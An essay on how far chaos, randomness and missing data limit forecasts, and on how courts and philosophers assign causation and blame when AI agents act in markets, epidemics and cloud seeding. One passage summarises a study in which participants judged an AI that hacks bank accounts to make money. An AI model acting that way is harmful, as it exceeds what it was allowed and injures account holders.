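Some features of a chaotic ecosystem may still be steady. *Chaotic turnover of rare and abundant species* (Mallmin, Traulsen and De Monte, 2024) describes a simulated community in which each species switched unpredictably between long periods of rarity and short periods of abundance, while the overall proportions of rare and common species stayed the same. An ecologist could have forecast those proportions without knowing which species would be common the next year.

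### Epidemics

An epidemic can be hard to predict without being chaotic. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain. In their model, healthy people enter confinement at a rate q and leave it at a rate p. If each case infects R₀ other people at the start, then once the lockdown has taken full effect each case infects

R = R₀ × p/(p + q)

The epidemic shrinks if R is below 1 and keeps growing if it is above 1. With an R₀ of 3, R is 0.75 if people enter confinement three times as fast as they leave, and the epidemic dies out. If they enter only one and a half times as fast, R is 1.2 and the epidemic continues until it runs out of people to infect. Growth slows at first either way, so a health ministry cannot tell from a slowdown which of the two it is facing.

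A forecast based on Spanish data up to 29 March 2020 gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring the epidemic to a peak. The peak came around 18 April, but this does not make the forecast wrong, because it assumed that the existing measures would continue and the government tightened them on 30 March. A forecast made on the day of the peak began to diverge from the real numbers after about two weeks. Three weeks after the peak, estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 still ranged over about three months.

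Castro and colleagues then repeated the exercise with error-free simulated data, and the range of possible futures was still very wide. They conclude that better data are necessary but not sufficient. However, their fitting procedure allowed for noise even when there was none, so the test does not show how well someone could forecast if they knew the data were perfect.

A more optimistic result comes from Scarpino and Petri (2019), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, who studied weekly American records of nine diseases, including measles, influenza and polio. Their measure, permutation entropy, looks at the order of successive values. Three weekly counts can come in six orders, such as steadily rising, steadily falling or up and then down. If pᵢ is the share of the record in which order i occurs, the predictability score is

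χ = 1 − (−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln 6

A record scores 0 if all six orders are equally common, about 0.61 if only two occur and do so equally often, and 1 if the order is always the same. The sequences in the study varied in length.

Most single outbreaks scored high on predictability, but the scores fell as the records grew longer and included several outbreaks. Scarpino and Petri think this is because the way a disease spreads changes over time. In Texas, for example, measles became less predictable by this measure soon after vaccination began.

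The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Scarpino and Petri measured how much pattern an outbreak has, while Castro and colleagues tried to predict when one particular event in it would happen. A count that rises every week gets a perfect score of 1 on Scarpino and Petri's measure, but this regularity doesn't show when the rise will end, and a health ministry needs that date to choose when to close schools.

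Epidemic forecasters mostly predict only a few weeks ahead. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combines forecasts from dozens of teams. These cover hospital admissions in the current week and the next three, according to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. Researchers generally accept that accuracy declines rapidly after a month, according to *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*.

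Even within that month, turning points are hard to forecast. *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* found that 14-day forecasts of influenza admissions performed worst around the late-December peak, though the ranges meant to contain the true number 90% of the time did so about that often. Australia's combined COVID-19 forecasts performed worst during the first Omicron wave, according to *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*.

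Giving more weight to models that have recently been accurate does not always improve a combined forecast. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (2026) notes that this worked well for COVID-19 deaths, where the same models stayed accurate, but less well for cases, where the best model changed from week to week.

The health ministry's agent closed the schools a week before the expected peak, which was within the range of these forecasts. The care home outbreak came four months later, far beyond that range.

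### Markets and forecasts that defeat themselves

Nobody has measured a predictability horizon for markets comparable to the one for plankton. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) says that markets are probably chaotic to some extent, because so many people interact in them in complicated ways. This is hard to confirm, because tests for chaos need a long record from a system whose rules stay the same, and a market's traders, technology and regulations keep changing. News also arrives from outside every day, and its effects can look like chaos. Benincà's team could shut out most such disturbances by keeping the plankton in a laboratory tank, but markets can't be isolated in this way.

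AI Impacts suggests thinking of markets as "anti-inductive", meaning that patterns tend to disappear once people notice them. Suppose wheat costs $200 a tonne in March and a trusted forecast puts the October price at $240. If storage and interest cost $15, anyone who buys in March and sells in October can expect to make $25 a tonne. Traders will buy until the March price reaches about $225. The higher price may also persuade farmers to plant more wheat and millers to use less, which would keep the October price below $240. The forecast would then be wrong because people believed it, even if it was right when made.

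A forecast can also come true because people believe it, as when a predicted bread shortage leads households to buy up the bread. A better model does not remove the problem. It may give one trader an advantage for a while, but once other traders use it, their trades become part of what it has to predict.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points from its opening level and recovered much of the loss within minutes. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint staff report that September. Its account centres on the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index:

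1. Worries about European government debt had already made the market nervous. By 2:30 p.m., offers to buy the E-Mini had fallen to less than half their morning level.
2. At 2:32 a mutual fund group started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it held. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however little time it took.
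3. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. At about 2:41 they began selling them again. Contracts passed rapidly back and forth between these firms, which raised the trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.
4. In four and a half minutes the E-Mini fell by more than 5%. At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically paused trading in it for five seconds, after which the price began to recover.
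5. Meanwhile many automated traders in individual shares had paused or withdrawn. With few genuine offers left, some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The report said the fund's order played a leading part in starting the crash. It noted that an earlier sale of similar size by the same trader had taken more than five hours, while this one took about 20 minutes. The exchange's owner, CME Group, disputed the emphasis, pointing out that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and that the program had sold more than half of the contracts while prices were rising. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with "spoofing" (placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel) on that day and others. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. Regulators said his orders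 had contributed to the imbalance in the market, but how much they mattered is also disputed.

CME's figures weaken the claim that the order's size alone caused the crash. They do not rule out that the order helped start the crash, since prices had already collapsed by the time the program sold the second half. The order probably contributed to the crash in a market that was already short of buyers, and the same order might have had little effect on a calmer day.

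The crash shows that automated traders can amplify one another's actions within minutes, but it is weak evidence of chaos. Showing chaos would require comparing that afternoon with another that began almost identically, and there was no such afternoon. Prices also returned close to their earlier levels, whereas in a chaotic system two slightly different histories normally stay apart. But not everyone who sold at the bottom got their money back, so a disturbance can fade from prices and still affect particular people.

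The pension fund's agent spread its order over several hours, so it resembled the earlier five-hour sale more than the sale on 6 May 2010. A program that sold without regard to price would be a different case, because its deployer could have read about what might happen at any time since 2010.

### Four causes of unpredictability

The plankton, the epidemics and the crash were hard to predict for different reasons, and better models help with only some of them:

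- **Chaos** makes small errors grow, so better data and models buy only limited extra time, as they do for weather. AI Impacts points out that this limit applies to any intelligence, however advanced.
- **Randomness** comes from events that no usable model can determine in advance, such as whether an infected visitor happens to sit beside a particular resident. A better model can give more accurate odds, but the outcome stays uncertain.
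- **Missing data** hide the present state of the system. More measurement reduces this uncertainty directly.
- **People's reactions to forecasts** change the outcome. A model can sometimes allow for these reactions, but improving it may also increase the number of people who react.

Randomness alone can be enough to make an outbreak unpredictable. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* examines a simple model of outbreaks that eventually die out by themselves. Let ρ be the average number of people each case infects, which must be below 1. For an outbreak that starts with one case, the average final size is 1/(1 − ρ), and the standard deviation divided by the average is

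√(ρ(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

If ρ is 0.8, the average outbreak has 5 cases, but the standard deviation is about 13. Most outbreaks infect hardly anyone and a few infect dozens. The standard deviation exceeds the average unless people recover or leave circulation at least 2.41 times as fast as they infect others. This variation remains even if the forecaster knows ρ exactly, so an epidemiologist could have known everything about how the virus spreads in care homes and still not have known whether the next introduction would kill nobody or thirty people.

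An epidemic's timing can be easier to forecast than its size. *Fundamental Limits to the Precision of Early Warning Systems for Epidemics* (Drake, 2005) cites a study of meningitis in which seasonal winds were a good guide to when epidemics would occur but not to how many people would fall ill.

Missing data also make epidemics harder to predict. *Predictability limit of partially observed systems* takes the weekly records of eight of the diseases that Scarpino and Petri studied and keeps only a fraction of the reported infections. The smaller the fraction, the less predictable the record becomes. More testing would help reduce this kind of unpredictability, but not the kind caused by randomness.

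In real data, the causes of unpredictability are often hard to separate. *Differences in initial abundances reveal divergent dynamic structures in Gause's predator–prey experiments* reports that chaos, other nonlinear effects and randomness all made prediction worse in a laboratory system with only two species. Randomness can also promote chaos. In a plankton model in *Plankton Communities Behave Chaotically Under Seasonal or Stochastic Temperature Forcings*, random swings in water temperature pushed an otherwise stable community towards chaos.

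The distinction affects what anyone could have asked of the three deployers. The agricultural agency might have surveyed the district's hoverflies before the release, and the health ministry might have tested more people. But more data would not have let either of them predict chance encounters in a care home or the next spring's winds. If a deployer says that a harm was unpredictable, it is worth asking how much of the uncertainty the deployer could have removed by collecting more data.

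### Many AI agents acting at once

Many AI agents in the same market or health system might make it harder to forecast, partly because of their speed. If a disturbance doubles each time the participants react to one another, ten doublings take ten hours when they react once an hour and ten seconds when they react once a second. The forecast horizon would shrink in proportion, much as Benincà and colleagues expect a food web's horizon to depend on how quickly its organisms reproduce. But the disturbance may not double, since reactions can also damp it, as when traders buy a share because it has become cheap.

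Similarity is another reason. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes experiments in which copies of the same model had to choose between two options or wait. In one test, the agents saw a record of an earlier success, and in all 24 trials every agent chose the same option. They did not need to communicate, because copies with the same information were likely to give the same answer. This was enough to explain the average loss from crowding. The experimenters also gave each agent a private random number and told it to take the less popular option if the number was low.

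A group of identical agents can be predictable and still react sharply to small changes. Suppose 100 copies of a trading agent each have a 5% chance of selling when wheat costs $201 and a 95% chance when it costs $199. A forecaster who knows the price can predict the number of sellers quite well, about 5 at $201 and about 95 at $199. But a forecaster who is uncertain about the price by 1% can't tell whether almost none or almost all of them will sell. A hundred people with different thresholds would start selling at different prices, so the total would change more gradually.

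*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well agents coordinate by comparing one agent acting for several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The 77 scenarios, in four settings, all involved a shared resource such as a clinic's calendar. In one setting, agents acting for researchers had to divide a computing budget that was too small for all the researchers' jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they could not. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

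Small differences in timing sometimes affected the outcome. In another setting, agents had to place a joint order or booking that respected one user's special request. The agent that completed the order had almost always been sent the request, but it had seen the request before going ahead in only 47 to 67% of cases. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed most of the Claude teams' failed attempts.

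These failures are not inevitable. In the clinic setting, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of the Opus 5 teams from about 70% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. This improvement shows that poor results can come from how deployers instruct their agents. It doesn't show that teams are better, because the single agent had not received the same instructions.

Paliskara and colleagues' results do not show that adding agents shortens a predictability horizon, because they measured how well the groups performed, and a group can perform badly in a predictable way. A more direct test would copy the method Selz and Craig used on weather models. An experimenter could run a simulated market of AI agents many times from the same starting state, change one small order in half of the runs, and measure how long it takes before the two sets differ from each other by more than the runs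 within each set do. The experimenter could then vary the number of agents, their speed and how many share a model. Without such measurements, the case for a shorter horizon rests mainly on the flash crash and on reasoning about the agents' speed and similarity.

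## When a later event counts as the agent's doing

In the pension fund, beetle and school cases, the harm would not have happened without the agent's act, so each case meets what lawyers call the "but for" test of causation. Davis and St.-Amand, in *Proof of Legal Causation in Weather Modification Litigation*, cite the American Law Institute's 1965 version, under which careless conduct is not a legal cause of harm that would have happened anyway. They add that a claimant must prove a causal link even under strict liability.

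The test rules out hardly any possible causes in a chaotic system, but it rules out many in everyday cases. If a car with a broken tail light hits a pedestrian who steps out in front of it, the broken light did not cause the accident, because the car would have hit the pedestrian anyway.

### Why almost every earlier act passes

Past the predictability horizon, a world where the agent sold the wheat futures and a world where it did not are no more alike than two worlds chosen at random. Suppose the importer has a 1% chance of going bankrupt in a typical October. Without the sale, it would still have had a 99% chance of surviving, so the sale has about a 99% chance of passing the test. The same is true of the miller's decision to wait a day, and of a wrong number that kept another trader on the phone for a minute in March. All of these acts are more likely to pass when the harm is rarer.

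The sale probably saved somebody too. If there are 100 such importers, about one fails in each world, but usually not the same one.

All this assumes that the market is chaotic, which nobody has shown. In a market that damps small disturbances, fewer acts would count as causes. The result also depends on how precisely the claimant describes the harm. A late frost somewhere in the region might have come that spring whatever anyone did the year before, but a frost in one valley on one night depended on nearly everything people had done. Courts limit which acts count by also requiring "proximate cause", a close enough connection between act and harm, which depends largely on foreseeability.

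### Whether there is a fact about what would have happened

The but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The philosopher Alan Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that for distant effects there is often no fact about what would have happened otherwise. He is criticizing the moral theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences, though the but-for test relies on the same sort of statement.

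Suppose first that some events are a matter of chance. If a coin was not tossed yesterday, it is wrong to say that it would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails, had it been tossed, because it might have done either. Some philosophers, following Robert Stalnaker, call such statements indeterminate rather than false, but they are not true on either view. If a care home has an even chance of an outbreak each winter, then on Hájek's argument it is not true that the home would have escaped one if the schools had stayed open, nor that it would have had one anyway.

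The argument is weaker for the importer, which had a 99% chance of survival. Hájek thinks even statements about very likely outcomes are false, but he says his main argument does not depend on this. A court could reasonably accept that the importer would have survived. It would have more trouble determining how much money the importer would have made, which it would need to know to set damages.

Now suppose that the present state of the world fixes the future. "If the agent had not sold" does not specify what it would have done instead. It might have held the wheat, sold half, or sold everything in April. Hájek's example is a person who might have gone to the pub. Arriving a millisecond later could eventually change which children are born, and "going to the pub" does not specify the arrival time that precisely. Even an exact time would not help much, because the future depends on the state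 of the whole world, of which one person's arrival is a tiny part.

Hájek objects to the obvious reply, which is to change only the act and keep everything else as it actually was. He argues that an act disturbs the electromagnetic field around it, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of light, so very little stays independent of the act for long. In a world without chance, a different act also requires either a broken law of nature or a different past. Either could come about in many ways, which may lead to different futures.

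This answer seems too strong for legal purposes, because a court could stipulate that the comparison is with the same world at 10 a.m., minus one order. Selz and Craig made a similar comparison when they ran a weather model from nearly identical states. In a model without randomness, the second run gives a definite answer. Nobody could write down the starting state of the real market, so even if the stipulation creates a fact about what would have happened, no court could discover it.

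Some philosophers believe that facts about what would have happened are basic features of reality. They compare them with facts about the future. "This coin will land heads" may be true before the toss, although nobody knows it yet. Hájek replies that the toss settles the prediction, but nothing settles how an untossed coin would have landed. He adds that a person who knew these facts still could not use them, because nobody can time their arrival at a pub to the millisecond. Software can time an order much more precisely than a person can time an arrival, but it cannot control when everyone else acts.

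One of three solutions Hájek considers is to count only short-term effects, described loosely. For example, the wheat price would plausibly have been slightly higher that afternoon without the sale. However, he objects that this fails even over short periods when chance is involved. If someone connects a doomsday device to a coin toss, billions of people might die, but it is not true that they would, even though connecting the device is obviously terrible.

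Hájek prefers to replace statements about what would have happened with statements about chances, which are much less sensitive to small details than outcomes are. If someone drops balls through a board of pegs, nobody can predict where any one ball will land, but moving the release point left moves the whole pile left. Critics have suggested that many events may have no definite chance. Hájek responds that physics already needs objective chances, and that it is enough to know which of two chances is greater.

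The remaining option uses a rational person's degrees of belief. These may be too vague to rank two acts, and if any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, a person could excuse almost anything. Hájek would require beliefs to match known chances, but he admits that the theory of how else evidence should constrain them is at an early stage. Both probabilistic options still look more useful to a court than searching for the one true alternative history.

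### How much the act raised the chance

Let P₁ be the chance of the harm with the act and P₀ the chance without it. The part of the risk that the act added, as a share of the whole, is

1 − P₀/P₁

Epidemiologists call this the attributable fraction. Suppose selling the wheat raises the importer's chance of bankruptcy from 1.0% to 1.2%. The fraction is 1 − 1.0/1.2, or about 17%. Out of 100,000 importers in this position, 1,200 would go bankrupt instead of 1,000, and the extra 200 are about 17% of the 1,200.

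Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true. If a court applies that standard to the attributable fraction, the fraction has to exceed 50%, so the act must more than double the risk. The sale would have to raise the chance of bankruptcy from 1.0% to more than 2.0%.

The but-for calculation gave 99% because it ignored the importers that the sale saved. In a stable market, the 1,200 bankruptcies might be the 1,000 that would have happened anyway plus 200 more. In a fully chaotic one, only about 12 importers would fail both with and without the sale, and the sale would ruin 1,188 others and save 988. The totals are the same in both markets, so the number of failures can't show which kind of market it was.

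The attributable fraction is a better guide to responsibility because it identifies acts that made ruin more common. One of the 1,188 might think it unfair to subtract the 988, but without the subtraction, the sale is no different from the wrong number, which also changed who was ruined.

The attributable fraction differs across the three cases. If the wheat sale only changed which importers failed, its fraction is zero. The school closure reduced infections, so it may have made outbreaks in care homes less likely. If it cut the risk from 3% to 2%, the fraction is negative, even though thirty people died in an outbreak that would not otherwise have happened. If no others of their species lived nearby, the beetles could not have crowded out the hoverfly without the release. P₀ is then zero and the fraction is 100%, however unlikely the harm was.

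The beetle result depends on comparing the release with releasing no beetles. The agent's choice of valley may have added nothing to the risk compared with releasing them in the next valley. That supports holding the agency responsible for the release but not for the choice of valley.

### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, put numbers on responsibility in a different way. They start with a case in which the but-for test misses a cause. Suzy and Billy throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it anyway, so Suzy's throw fails the test. Chockler and Halpern count an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in suitably changed circumstances, such as Billy's not throwing. Further conditions ensure that Billy's throw does not count. If k is the smallest number of other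 facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act, the act's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1)

An act that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so each voter scores 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each voter on the winning side scores 1.

Suppose the importer fails if at least six funds sell wheat, and eleven do. Each fund scores 1/6. In the chaotic version, the bankruptcy already depends on the agent's sale, so k is 0 and the sale scores 1. The miller's delay and the wrong number also score 1, which is possible because the scores need not add up to one. The measure reduces responsibility when there were more causes than the outcome needed, but not when the act was remote. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this approach with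 the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which looks for a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. In a chaotic market, a sufficient set would have to include nearly everything that happened in March, so Wright's test would not rule out many causes either.

Blame, for Chockler and Halpern, is the degree of responsibility that someone should expect before acting. For each situation s that the person thinks possible, multiply its probability by the degree of responsibility r they would have in it, and add the results:

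blame = Σ Pr(s) × r(s)

If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has a live bullet but not which one, the marksman who fires the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. But each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the importer will fail, and that any failure would almost certainly depend on the sale, its degree of blame for selling is about 0.01. Its degree of blame for holding the wheat would also be about 0.01, so the number does not help to judge the choice. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left alternative actions and intentions out of their definition.

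Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, bring the alternatives in. For an act a, an alternative a′ and a harm φ, they define

δ = max(0, Pr(φ given a) − Pr(φ given a′))

This is the amount by which the act raised the chance of the harm, or zero if it did not raise it. They then reduce the blame if the alternative would have cost more. With c for the cost of an act,

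blame = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

N is larger than the cost of any available act, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. The final degree of blame is the highest value over all the alternatives. The cost term explains why people do not usually blame someone for refusing to die to save someone else.

If selling gives a 1.2% chance of bankruptcy and holding gives 1.0%, the difference, δ, is 0.002. If holding would have cost pensioners 2 units more than selling, and N is 10, the blame falls from 0.002 to 0.0016. If the sale only changed who failed, the blame is zero, which seems right.

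This measure uses a difference in chances and the attributable fraction uses a ratio, so the two can rank acts in opposite orders. In the table, the alternative is no more burdensome than the act.

| Chance without the act | Chance with the act | Attributable fraction | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1.0% | 1.2% | 17% | 0.002 |
| 0% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.001 |
| 40% | 60% | 33% | 0.2 |

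Only the act in the third row meets the more-likely-than-not standard, although the act in the fourth row adds 200 times as much risk. The ratio is better for deciding whether the act caused a harm that has already happened, while the difference is better for judging the decision to act.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is hard to apply when many agents each contribute a little to a harm. If every fisherman in a fleet expects the others to overfish, each can say that holding back would make almost no difference. Each then has very little blame for the collapse of the fish stocks, while the fleet considered as a single agent has a degree of blame close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the fleet's blame among the fishermen. A company that runs a hundred copies of one trading agent has a weaker excuse than any of the fishermen, because it can change what all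 hundred copies do.

### Whose probabilities to use

These degrees of blame depend on whose probabilities go into the formula. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The degree of blame is zero if it is calculated from what the doctor believed, but high if it is calculated from what the doctor would have believed after reading the medical literature and taking the patient's blood pressure. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also reject using the actual beliefs of a drunk driver who thinks an accident is unlikely. Their formula works with any set of probabilities, so people still have to argue about which set is appropriate.

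Suppose the pension fund's agent tests its order on a market model in which small disturbances always die out. The model gives a 1.0% chance of bankruptcy whether the agent sells or holds, so the agent's degree of blame is zero by its own probabilities. A model that accounted for how few buyers there were that morning would have given a 1.2% chance if the agent sold. If the agent ought to have used that model, its degree of blame is 0.002.

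A good reason to prefer the probabilities the agent ought to have had is that, if only its actual beliefs counted, a developer could keep the agent's blame at zero by training it never to consider effects on third parties. What the agent ought to have believed depends on what the developer could have taught it and what data the deployer could have given it, so a low estimate may be the developer's or deployer's fault.

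Judging the agent against perfect knowledge would set the standard too high. For someone who knew everything about a market without chance, each probability would be 0 or 1. Some available alternative, such as selling a minute later, would almost certainly have spared the importer, and if it cost nothing extra, the agent's degree of blame would be 1. Nobody could have had that knowledge in March. Beyond the predictability horizon, the best probabilities anyone could have had may be the same for selling and holding, in which case the blame is zero.

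Hindsight also distorts the result. Chockler and Halpern note that the doctor's degree of blame probably rises if we recalculate it using the doctor's beliefs after the death. In the chaotic wheat market, the expected degree of responsibility is about 0.01 before the sale and about 0.99 after the importer fails, although the decision has not changed.

### Seeded clouds and single storms

Cloud seeding, the release of particles that make water in clouds freeze or fall as rain, has produced real disputes of this kind. On 13 October 1947, US military aircraft dropped crushed dry ice into a hurricane that was moving out to sea about 415 miles east of Jacksonville, Florida. *70th Anniversary of the first hurricane seeding experiment*, from the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, reports that when the scientists returned the next day, the hurricane had turned sharply left and was heading west. It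 hit Savannah, Georgia, on the 15th, killing one person and causing $2 million of damage in Georgia and South Carolina.

Irving Langmuir, who ran the General Electric laboratory behind the experiment, said he was "99% sure" that the seeding had changed the storm's course. The head of the US Weather Bureau disagreed, and three of his meteorologists found an earlier hurricane that had followed a similar track without seeding. The threats of lawsuits eventually faded. The earlier hurricane showed that P₀ was not zero, but a single case could not establish how large it was or whether the seeded storm would have turned anyway. Chaos is an unlikely explanation for a turn within a day, because in Selz and Craig's simulations small differences took about two weeks to reach the largest weather patterns. The dry ice would have needed a strong direct effect to turn the storm that quickly.

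The same mistake about P₀ recurred on a larger scale. Between 1962 and 1983, the US government's Project STORMFURY tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them. It seeded four storms on eight days, and on four of those days the winds dropped by 10 to 30%. According to NOAA, researchers later found that unseeded hurricanes often weaken in the same way, and that most hurricanes contain too little supercooled water for seeding to work.

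In the Michigan case that Davis and St.-Amand analyse, the farmer Michael Reinbold sued the rainmaker Irving Krick's company for $37,500 after a storm destroyed crops on 11 July 1972. A ground generator 145 miles from the farm had released 5.5 grams of silver iodide between midnight and 11 a.m., and the storm struck between 2 and 4 p.m. Reinbold had to prove that the particles reached the area and that the storm would not have happened without them. Witnesses described a downpour of a kind expected less than once a century, on a day when the forecast gave a 10% chance of rain. In 1974 the jury found for Krick's company. Davis and St.-Amand's account is not neutral, since St.-Amand had testified for the defence, but the verdict is easy to understand, because the storm's rarity showed that P₀ was small without showing that P₁ was any larger.

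*California Wildfires and the Legal Implications of Cloudseeding* (2025) concludes that it is practically impossible to prove that cloud seeding caused a particular harm. It notes that estimates of how much seeding increases rain or snow range from 2% to 29%, well short of the 51% that a claimant needs. This confuses the increase in rain or snow with the probability that seeding caused the harm. If a river is close to the top of its banks, 10% more rain could more than double the chance of a flood. The essay also states that seeding caused the 1972 flood in Rapid City, South Dakota, which killed 238 people, but scientists who investigated it concluded that it would have happened without seeding.

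The essay is more persuasive about repeated seeding. A ski resort that loses snow to a rival's seeding upwind could compare whole seasons and claim for the total, without connecting any one flight with any one snowfall. This works for the same reason that climate is easier to forecast than weather. An agent that makes thousands of similar trades might be held responsible in this way for their combined effect on prices, even if nobody could trace a bankruptcy to one trade.

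The most recent dispute followed the floods in central Texas on 4 July 2025, which had killed at least 89 people when Bloomberg published *Misinformation on Cloud Seeding Swirls After Deadly Texas Floods* (2025). A company called Rainmaker had seeded clouds in the state two days before the floods, and DW reported that the timing encouraged people to blame it. The Daily Herald reported that Rainmaker's plane had released about 70 grams of silver iodide into two clouds more than 100 miles from Kerr County, where the floods struck, and that less than half a centimetre of rain followed. Czopek (2025) found in *Naturally occurring rainfall caused deadly Texas flooding* that the clouds broke up the same afternoon. Meteorologists attributed the flood to the remains of Tropical Storm Barry.

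Scientists quoted in Science Feedback's *Texas floods not caused by cloud seeding or dam release* say the seeding had effectively no influence on the floods. That is compatible with the butterfly effect. The flight may well have changed which Texas towns had rain in August, but it was as likely to prevent rain in a given town as to cause it. A disturbance that small would hardly have had time to change a major storm in two days. The accusation that the seeding caused the floods therefore fails both the but-for test and the probabilistic test.

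### How people judge a chain that includes an AI

Juries and the public judge causation without calculating attributable fractions. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants to rate causes from 0 to 100. In their basic story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and it does so by hacking bank accounts. The 50 participants in the first study rated the AI's causal role in the losses at 80 on average and the user's at 42. Blame ratings were similar, at 78 and 45.

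The result reversed when the user told the AI to hack the accounts. Participants then rated the user 82 and the AI 62 as causes of the losses. The gap in blame was wider, with the user at 87 and the AI at 47. Yet participants thought the losses were about as likely to have happened without the AI as without the user, so their judgments of cause must have rested on more than the but-for test. In explaining their answers in the first study, they most often mentioned intention and foreseeability, followed by autonomy and broken rules.

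Giving the AI still more autonomy made no significant difference to its causal rating, which was 78 when it chose to seek money and power without any instruction and 80 when the user had chosen the goal. Participants judged people more harshly for doing the same thing. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose to hack banks, the person's causal rating was about 92.

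The stories all involved deliberate crimes, so they provide little direct evidence about a lawful wheat sale. If people look for intention, foreseeability and broken rules, they would find none of them in the pension fund case. Carro and Lagnado also cite earlier research in which the stability of a causal chain affected people's judgments, and the chain from the sale to the bankruptcy is very unstable.

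Another of the studies added a developer that had skipped security tests that might have revealed the problem. Participants rated the developer's causal role in the losses about as high as the AI's, although the developer was further removed from them. With the developer added, the user's ratings fell and the AI's barely changed. After an unforeseeable harm, a jury might look for a similar omission by the developer and could probably find one, because no developer runs every possible test.

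## Whether unforeseeable effects should change what an agent does

In March, the pension fund's agent could not have predicted that a grain importer would fail in October, but it could have predicted that any large sale would change thousands of later events, some for the worse. Whether this should have affected its decision is a separate question from whether anyone deserves blame afterwards. Philosophers discuss the first question under the heading of cluelessness, which means having no idea which of two acts will have better consequences overall.

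### Lenman's argument

James Lenman gave the problem its best-known form in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), a paper against consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Shiller's *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* quotes a story from it. Around 100 BC, a bandit called Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany. On a whim, he spares a pregnant woman, Angie, who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. By consequentialist standards, perhaps he should not have spared her.

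Richard's act had such large effects because it changed which people later existed. Much smaller acts can do this too. If a delay in traffic makes a couple conceive a few seconds later, a different sperm will probably fertilise the egg, and they will have a different child. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) break the argument into steps, which come to this:

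1. Acts that change who comes into existence usually have enormous effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most serious acts, such as killing, do this directly, and a great many trivial acts do it indirectly.
3. The foreseeable consequences of all these acts are therefore a tiny part of their actual consequences.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
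5. If consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever tell whether they are acting rightly.
6. But people can tell that Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, so consequentialism is false.

One response is to narrow what counts as a consequence. In everyday speech, a coincidence or another person's free decision often breaks a causal chain. The miller and the shipowner both made free decisions after the wheat sale, so on this view the importer's bankruptcy was not a consequence of the sale. According to the MIT notes, this response may give up what made consequentialism attractive. The reasons for giving to famine relief do not seem to depend on whether a drought or a corrupt government caused the famine.

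Rejecting consequentialism does not remove the problem of unforeseeable effects. Greaves (2016) points out in *Cluelessness* that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. An AI agent that chooses between acts by predicting their outcomes therefore faces the problem whatever moral theory its developer holds.

### Why distant effects need not fade or cancel

The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested in 1903, with some hesitation, that an act's effects become negligible after a while. J. J. C. Smart later compared them to ripples on a pond. Greaves answers with the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across a road. Both then reach every later point on their way home at a different time, and they delay or speed up other people by a few seconds. Sooner or later this changes which child some couple conceives. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from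 it, is then an effect of the help. The number of people whose existence depends on the act grows with each generation.

Greaves assumes that the present state of the world fixes the future, so there is a fact about what each act would have led to. Hájek disputes this. Shiller argues that if chance events are common, effects do fade in one important sense, because each act leaves open a vast number of possible futures, and the proportions of good and bad ones are almost the same for every act. Sparing Angie made Hitler's existence possible, but it may hardly have changed the chance of some genocidal dictator arising in the twentieth century.

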